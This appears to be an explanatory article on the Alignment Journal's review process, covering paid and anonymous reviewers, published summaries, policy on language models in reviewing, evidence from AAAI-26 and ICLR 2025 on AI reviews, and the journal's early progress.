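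Paying reviewers can cause problems. The journal's founders expect that reviewers might dispute an editor's judgement of quality, that editors might favour friends, and that academics might see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable donations. Paying by the page also gives editors a reason to prefer short papers. Some of the best-qualified reviewers, including most staff of the UK AI Security Institute, cannot accept payment. The founders plan to let them direct the money to charity, but admit this is a weaker incentive.

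**Publishing a summary.** For each accepted paper, one reviewer writes a few paragraphs to help readers decide whether to read it, giving detail that a karma score cannot. The organisers tried this at their 2025 conference, where Abram Demski submitted a paper on when an agent that follows a certain decision theory would choose to keep following it. In the summary, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann explained why a definition in the paper might be useful, but warned that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and that anyone hoping for surprising mathematics might be disappointed.

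Authors who cannot agree with the reviewers and editors on a summary's wording may withdraw the paper, in which case the journal publishes nothing. The harshest summaries are therefore the least likely to appear. Rejected papers also get no summary, so the next person with the same idea cannot learn from what the reviewers found, whereas criticism of a bad forum post stays beneath it.

Reviewers remain anonymous during the discussion, and under the provisional plan the journal names them by default if it accepts the paper. This lets junior researchers criticise senior ones safely, but a reviewer who unfairly gets a good paper rejected never has to defend the review publicly. As a partial remedy, the journal lists papers under review on its website and lets anyone volunteer to review them. Volunteers are likely to be interested in the paper, which was one advantage of forum comments, but editors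 still have to watch for friends and rivals of the author.

### Language models as reviewers

LessWrong makes authors mark text that a language model wrote. The Alignment Journal's provisional policy is more permissive. Authors, reviewers and editors may use models freely but are responsible for every claim they make, and reviewers must tick a box to disclose any use of them. The editors may also look at a paper's score on an AI-text detector, but only as a hint to read more closely.

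The best evidence on how well models review papers comes from AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Its organisers gave all 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation. This took less than 24 hours and cost under $1 a paper. According to the Alignment Journal's account of 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. Their main complaints were that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty and importance and paid too much attention to minor faults. Only 13.8% of reviewers said that the AI review had changed their evaluation.

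The survey was voluntary, and authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers, perhaps because a review without a score could not get their paper rejected. Even so, the AI reviews were strong on technical detail, where Shah thought forum commenters were weak. Forum users have much more to say about whether a result matters for alignment, so the two kinds of review could complement each other. A forum could commission AI reviews for every technical post at little cost, including those that get no comments.

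Models can also help people write better reviews. At ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference, a model checked more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews for vague or mistaken comments and sent private suggestions to the reviewers. 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their review, and evaluators who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time.

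Reviewers may defer to an AI report instead of reading the paper, so the Alignment Journal expects to show them one only after they have submitted their own. Some people surveyed at AAAI also feared that authors would tailor their papers to the models and that reviewers would gradually lose the skill of reviewing.

### Progress by October 2026

On 22 October 2026, the Alignment Journal's website listed four papers under review and none published. The editors had filled three of the nine reviewer places, and two papers had no reviewers. One paper takes a theorem that a sufficiently capable agent must contain a model of its environment and extends it to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe everything. Another surveys the weaknesses of more than 20 proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI.

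The founders' long-term aim is to publish a paper about a month after receiving it. They have promised to report turnaround times, reviewers' workload and authors' satisfaction, and to continue only if the community's response is good. None of those measures would show whether the reviewers catch mistakes. The AAAI team tested this for AI reviewers by using a model to insert errors into copies of 120 accepted papers, one error per copy, and counting how many the reviewing system found. The full system's detection rate was 21 percentage points higher than that of a model with a single prompt. The journal could run the same test on its paid reviewers, using papers whose authors had agreed to it, and post other altered copies on the Alignment Forum to see whether the reviewers or forum readers found more of the errors.
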